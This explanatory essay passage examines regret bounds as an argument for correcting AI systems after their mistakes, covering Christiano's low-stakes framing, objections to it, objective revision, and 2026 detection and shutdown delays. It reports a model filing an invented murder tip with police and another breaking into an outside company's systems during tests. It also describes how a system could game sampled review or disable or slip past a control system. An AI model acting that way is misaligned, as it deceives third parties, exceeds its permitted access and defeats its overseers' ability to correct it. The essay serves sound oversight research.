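where σ measures the noise in the rewards. This is sublinear for any fixed distribution, but the horizon must be very long for the bound to be useful. An agent that always abstains has a regret of at most T. With one feature and constants left out, the first term falls below T only after about 25 million rounds.

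The algorithm sees each reward immediately. If rewards arrived d rounds late, it could act up to d more times in a harmful cell before receiving the evidence. Liaw and Plaut list drifting inputs as an open problem. If rewards drifted, the algorithm would never discover that a closed cell had become safe, because abstaining reveals nothing. It would also be slow to close a cell that had become dangerous, because it averages all past results. If a cell averaged a reward of 0.5 over 5,000 rounds and then started giving −10 per round, its average would not fall below zero until after 250 bad results, with a total loss of 2,500.

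## What the bounds have been used to argue about AI oversight

In 2021 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano used a regret bound to describe a case in which it would be enough to correct an AI system's mistakes after it makes them. He was working on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. Developers have to find a training objective that rewards the right behaviour and make sure the system doesn't fail disastrously in a situation its training did not cover. Christiano wanted to study the choice of objective on its own, so he assumed that each decision had low stakes.

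### The low-stakes argument

The argument has four steps:

1. People care very little about any small number of the system's decisions. They care about its average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it.
2. Developers keep retraining the system on the decisions it actually faces.
3. When the inputs change, the system may do badly for a while, but retraining adapts it. Each decision matters little, so the total cost of adapting is small.
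4. Developers therefore don't have to prepare the system for every future situation. They need an objective that rewards the right decisions in the situations that arise.

The first step is to assume that no AI system could quickly seize resources or corrupt its own training. Christiano made this assumption to isolate one part of the problem and did not claim that it holds in the real world.

His formal definition uses two quantities. Let Uₜ(y) be the expected utility if the system outputs y in round t and a perfectly aligned system makes every later decision. The stakes, ρ, are the most that a single output can change Uₜ. The latency, k, is the number of rounds developers need to collect data and retrain, so that training on everything up to round t can affect the decision in round t + k. This makes k the same as the report age, d + 1. The goal is

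Utility of an aligned system − actual utility = O(ρk√T)

The product ρk is the damage the system can do before retraining catches up. The guarantee is useful only if that damage is small compared with everything at stake.

Uₜ includes the later effects of each output, which the usual definition of regret leaves out. For example, the shop that keeps charging 6 would earn more in the long run by charging 10. Charging 6 today and 10 tomorrow earns 600 + 500 = 1,100, while charging 10 on both days earns 500 + 1,000 = 1,500. Measured by Uₜ, each day at the lower price therefore costs 400, which is the shop's policy regret per day. In general, if yₜ is the actual output and y*ₜ the aligned one, the expected value of Uₜ₊₁(y*ₜ₊₁) equals Uₜ(yₜ), because both describe an aligned system taking over after round t. Adding up the differences Uₜ(y*ₜ) − Uₜ(yₜ) over all rounds therefore cancels the terms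 in between and leaves the gap between the outcome if an aligned system had acted from the start and the actual outcome.

Christiano worked through the case k = 1 and said that longer latencies are basically the same. His bound, which is ρk√T without its constant, is looser than necessary for convex losses. If ρ equals GD, the rotating learners described earlier have a regret of at most ρ√(kT) against a fixed comparator. With 10,000 rounds and a latency of 100, that is 1,000ρ. Christiano's bound gives 10,000ρ, which is as much as the system could lose by making the worst possible decision every time. The difference matters for fast systems. If a system makes ten times as many decisions in the same period, each with a tenth of the stakes, ρ√(kT) stays the same but ρk√T roughly triples.

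### Neural networks and moving targets

The √T bound for gradient descent requires convex losses, which neural networks do not have. Christiano conceded that he could not prove a similar bound for them. He argued that if training fails to find the best network, this handicaps aligned and unaligned systems alike, so the fair comparison is with the best model that training can find. He called this argument heuristic. The experiments he knew of were broadly consistent with it, and he said he would change his mind if new evidence contradicted it.

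The comparator is also a single model, which limits the kinds of change the argument covers. One model can respond correctly to many kinds of input, so new inputs do not necessarily move the comparator. For example, a translation system may start to receive contracts instead of emails while the right translation of each stays the same. But if the right response to the same input changes, the comparator has to move, and the bounds for dynamic regret apply. Under steady drift, worst-case regret then grows in proportion to T at any latency. Christiano noted that the aligned model in his proof may change over time, but this did not worry him. He expected similar methods to work and would have accepted a comparison with the most capable aligned model at the end of training. That model is also fixed, so the comparison would not cover a steady change in what people want.

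### An earlier guarantee for predictors

The approach goes back to *Online guarantees and AI control*, an earlier essay in which Christiano asked what people could safely build if they had an AI system that predicts well. He preferred to define predicting well by an online guarantee, which limits static regret against the best fixed predictor in some comparison class, whatever the sequence of cases. The alternative was to require good performance on new cases from the same distribution as the training data. He thought this almost impossible to apply rigorously, because the cases that come up in use normally differ from the training cases.

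The essay also describes how a system could meet this guarantee and still be useless. Suppose a predictor has to do as well as a human overall, but can also predict some trivial detail that looks random to people. Each time it gets the detail right it gains a point, which can offset a completely wrong answer to an important question. If it gains 1,000 points this way and people ask it 500 important questions, it can get all 500 wrong and still match the human's total.

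Christiano's remedy was to enlarge the comparison class to include a person who consults the predictor on trivial details but trusts human judgement on important questions. This combination would score much higher than the predictor alone, so a predictor that had to match it could not use gains on trivial details to offset poor answers to important questions. Christiano found this solution unsatisfying. The 2021 definition instead limits how much any one decision can matter.

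### Regret the system has not used up

A related objection came up in an online discussion of Christiano's plan to train AI systems that help supervise other AI systems. A critic first suggested that training might use up the regret that the bound allows. If a bound of √T holds at every horizon, the allowed regret rises only from 100 to 100.5 between round 10,000 and round 10,100. A system that had already reached the limit could make hardly any more mistakes in those rounds, however much its inputs changed.

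Christiano replied that using up the allowance is extremely infeasible. Developers would have to know the exact bound, which they don't, and find every mistake the system could make. The critic then noted that unused regret permits a run of errors later. If total regret is 1,000 below the bound, the system could get the next 1,000 questions wrong without violating the bound. The inspector's guarantee also limits total regret without preventing a long run of errors.

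Christiano agreed that 1,000 bad answers in a row were possible, but said that developers could ask 1,001 times, which would still be a tiny part of training. He was thinking of searching another model for dangerous flaws, where a wrong answer means one failed test, and developers can repeat the test before they rely on the model. The reply works for checks of this kind, but not for a deployed system whose answers take effect at once. Even for these checks, developers can't know how many repetitions are enough without knowing the bound.

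The critic further objected that the system might incur its unused regret at any time after deployment. People would then have to supply more feedback, perhaps far too slowly for a system that works much faster than they do. Christiano agreed, but said this was true of any machine-learning system, except that an unaligned one could get its new training data from the world. He hoped to break the human part of supervision into very simple questions that remain valid when circumstances change. He put the chance of reducing people's role to small questions, or removing it, at over 50 per cent, provided that his general method worked.

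### Feedback about the right thing

Retraining corrects only the mistakes that the feedback reveals. The low-stakes proof assumes that developers can calculate Uₜ exactly, and Christiano acknowledged that they can't. The best decision may depend on facts that nobody will learn for years. He therefore proposed a weaker goal, in which the system does as well as an aligned one in expectation, given what people believe at the time. Early signals can stand in for late outcomes only while they still predict those outcomes.

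People may also fail to understand what they are judging. Christiano described a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. Each decision would have low stakes, but things could still get much worse if nobody understood the pieces. In *Online guarantees and AI control* he had raised a similar doubt about training a system on questions people can answer and then asking it questions they can't. The system might learn to give the answers people would give instead of the correct ones, and no regret bound on the training questions would distinguish it from a system that had learned to answer correctly.

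Another limit is that regret only compares the system with other models. If every model in the comparison class is bad at a task, the system can have low regret and still perform badly. When asked about this, Christiano agreed that supporters of his approach also have to show that some model in the class does the task well.

A shortage of human reviewers is easier to deal with. If people check a random share of the decisions, the regret on that sample is, on average, the same share of the total regret. Christiano said that checking a share s would therefore multiply the regret bound by 1/s. When regret grows with the square root of the number of checked decisions, the factor is only 1/√s, close to the one that Lee and Kosorok found. The calculation fails if the system can tell which decisions people will check, because it could then behave differently on the others.

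### When a failure stops the correction

The low-stakes argument holds only if the retraining process survives the system's mistakes. Christiano himself called it the harder problem when a system fails under new conditions by dismantling the mechanism meant to correct it. In the definition, k then has no upper limit, and the guarantee does not cover this case or other irreversible errors.

Christiano proposed to deal with such failures separately, by training systems to keep a wide margin around anything that might be catastrophic. He hoped that developers could find a way to train for this, and that a system could keep the margin without becoming much worse at its task. A critic objected that people who use AI for something as important as preventing nuclear war can't treat catastrophe as a separate part of the job. Splitting the job into many small decisions helps if the errors are independent,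 but a system with a mistaken view of the world will tend to make the same error in all of them. Christiano agreed that the risk cannot be split off and said he had spoken carelessly.

The 2021 definition partly accounts for errors that add up. Suppose a bank can survive 599 bad loans but fails after the 600th. Uₜ takes all earlier decisions as given, so the whole loss from the failure counts toward the 600th loan, even though most of the loans look unimportant on their own. ρ is then very large, so the bank's lending doesn't count as low-stakes.

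One reader asked whether assuming fixed low stakes might favour training methods that raise the stakes in practice. Christiano answered that the assumption is about the problem people face, so it does not cover high stakes that a training method itself introduces. He admitted that the problem and the method are not perfectly separate, because Uₜ depends partly on the training procedure.

### Changing the objective along the way

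Christiano's argument assumes that people have a good objective and concerns whether retraining can keep up. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a system with an incomplete objective that people can revise while the system pursues it. In the paper's model, people care about several attributes of the world, but the objective covers only some of them. Resources are limited, so the system eventually improves the attributes in the objective by taking resources from the others. If large enough changes in any direction are either impossible or undesirable, and the neglected attributes can fall far enough, pursuing any fixed incomplete objective eventually makes people arbitrarily worse off.

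One example is a service that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each and the other two at 7, for a total of 16. The system's objective includes only revenue and engagement, so the system raises each by 0.1 a day and takes the resources equally from the other two. Utility peaks at 20 on day 40, when all four attributes equal 5. It falls back to 16 by day 60 and ends at about 14, when diversity and well-being reach zero.

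Now suppose that people review the objective at regular intervals. They can leave it alone, replace it or switch the system off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that each interval brings an improvement under two conditions:

- The objective contains the attributes that matter most at the moment, meaning those that add the most utility for the resources they use.
- The distance the system can move before the next review, which is its speed times the interval, stays within the region where progress on the objective is still progress overall.

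The safe interval in the example depends on when the review happens. The table shows how long people can leave the objective unchanged before utility falls back to its level at the review.

| Day of review | Utility at review | Time until the gain is lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.0 | 60 days |
| 30 | 19.7 | 18 days |
| 39 | 20.0 | 2 days |

Monthly reviews would therefore miss the turning point. On day 30, revenue and engagement still matter most, so people would have no reason to change the objective, and by day 60 the whole gain would be gone. If the system worked twice as fast, every interval in the last column would halve. As in the rules for drift, the limit applies to a speed multiplied by a time, but here the speed is the AI system's.

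The result also requires the system to be efficient, meaning that it reduces a neglected attribute only when this frees resources for the objective. Without that condition, the system might destroy a great deal for a negligible gain, and the safest choice would be to switch it off immediately. People must also see the current state at every review and be able to act on it at once. As with the inspector's resets, any delay in their information adds to the interval. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell stress that the system must not make it harder for people to change its objective.

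### Detecting, deciding and stopping

Both arguments use a single number for the response time. In practice, someone has to notice a problem, decide what to do and then do it. Two cases from 2026 show how different these delays can be.

On July 18, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an invented tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. This happened during an automated test in which the model made up tasks for random web pages and carried them out. Anthropic discovered the tip in its test logs 72 days later, on September 28, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on October 7, another nine days later, as the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it,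 but the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

Detection can take even longer. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a case from January 2026 in which a model broke into an outside company's systems during a test. A search of about 141,000 transcripts missed it, and Anthropic found it only after noticing in August that the search had left some transcripts out. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged.

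OpenAI's figure concerns a different stage, the time between a decision to stop or pause a job and the end of the model's output. Its system *Control Room*, which tracks the jobs that run models for research, halts the output within 35 seconds of that decision. This doesn't include the time needed to notice the problem and reach the decision. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that monitoring models check the reasoning and actions of the model in training, and either raise an alert or pause the job themselves. A paused job is refused the next time it asks for more output. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache that briefly stores earlier permissions.

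An agent that acts every five seconds could take seven more actions in 35 seconds and more than 1.2 million in 72 days. If detection takes 72 days, cutting the shutdown time from 35 seconds to zero shortens the total response by less than 0.001 per cent. A fast shutdown is useful mainly when an automatic monitor detects the problem and pauses the job without waiting for a person. Stopping a job limits the damage but does not retrain the model, so it does not shorten Christiano's latency k. It also could not have withdrawn a tip that the police website had already received.

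Control Room also guards against one way of disabling the correction process. If Control Room breaks down, or if someone switches it off or tampers with it, it refuses all requests for output by default. A model that disabled it would cut off its own output, although this would not stop a model that found a way to run outside the system.

In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic judged that the unintended actions it had found so far had minimal real-world impact. It still turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This limits what a mistake can do, which in Christiano's terms lowers the stakes ρ while the delay in detection is still long.
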